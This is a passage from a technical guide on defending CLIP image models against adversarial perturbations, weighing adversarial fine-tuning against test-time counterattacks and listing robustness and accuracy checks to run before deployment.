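Relying on adversarial fine-tuning alone makes sense when the task is narrow and fixed, the developer knows what kind of attack to expect, and the attacker is capable. An online marketplace that uses CLIP to spot banned goods is a plausible example. Its categories rarely change, so it can fine-tune on its own photographs and measure any loss of accuracy directly. Sellers have a motive to keep trying and can learn about the defences by uploading pictures and seeing which get through, so a secret test-time defence might not last long. Buyers must see the goods clearly, which limits how much a seller can change a picture.

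Adversarial fine-tuning gives little protection if attackers can easily exceed the perturbation limit used in training, as AdvFLYP's results at 4/255 showed. Fine-tuning is the practical choice when each query must use very little compute, or when the developer releases the model's weights and can't control how others run it.

Adversarial fine-tuning is a poor choice as the only defence for a general-purpose model, whose developer can't know which abilities users will need. It is also hard to justify when attacks are rare. The TeCoA model fine-tuned on TinyImageNet matches undefended CLIP's overall accuracy only when attackers have altered about 47% of the pictures. The counterattack matches it at about 5%, because it lowers clean accuracy so little, but that figure assumes attackers don't know about the counterattack. If attackers who do know cut robust accuracy to 1% or 2%, the counterattack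 would be worse than no defence, because undefended CLIP scores higher on both clean pictures (61.5%) and attacked ones (2.7%).

Fine-tuning a copy of CLIP leaves the original intact, so a developer could use the robust copy for the one task that attracts attackers and the original, perhaps defended by a counterattack, for search and everything else. Keeping both models takes some extra memory but avoids most of the problem of forgetting.

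### What to test before deployment

The following checks would catch most of the losses described so far:

1. **Compare three models.** Test the original model, a copy fine-tuned without attacks and the adversarially fine-tuned copy, with identical captions and image preparation. The middle one shows how much of the loss comes from the data.
2. **Use tasks that fine-tuning did not cover.** Take some from users' real requests. Add others that are unlike the fine-tuning data, such as satellite images, closely related species and the difficult photographs in ImageNet-A.
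3. **Set a limit for each task in advance.** An average can hide a collapse on a single task. Use enough pictures, too. With 1,000 per task, chance alone can move a score near 50% by about three points.
4. **Test the whole product.** An encoder that does well at classification may still make a vision-language model worse at reading small text. For a language model, count refusals separately from wrong answers.
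5. **Find out whether lost abilities are recoverable.** If accuracy drops on an important task, train a linear probe on the new embeddings. A good score means that the developer may be able to fix the problem without repeating the fine-tuning.
6. **Attack the complete system.** Include every test-time defence in the attack, and try at least one attack that uses only the system's answers. Then raise the budget to half of the full range. If accuracy stays above guessing, the attack is too weak and the earlier robust scores are unreliable.

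The developer should repeat these tests after any change to the weights, the captions or the defence. A new caption template can shift zero-shot scores by several points, and a new counterattack setting can shift clean accuracy by a similar amount.
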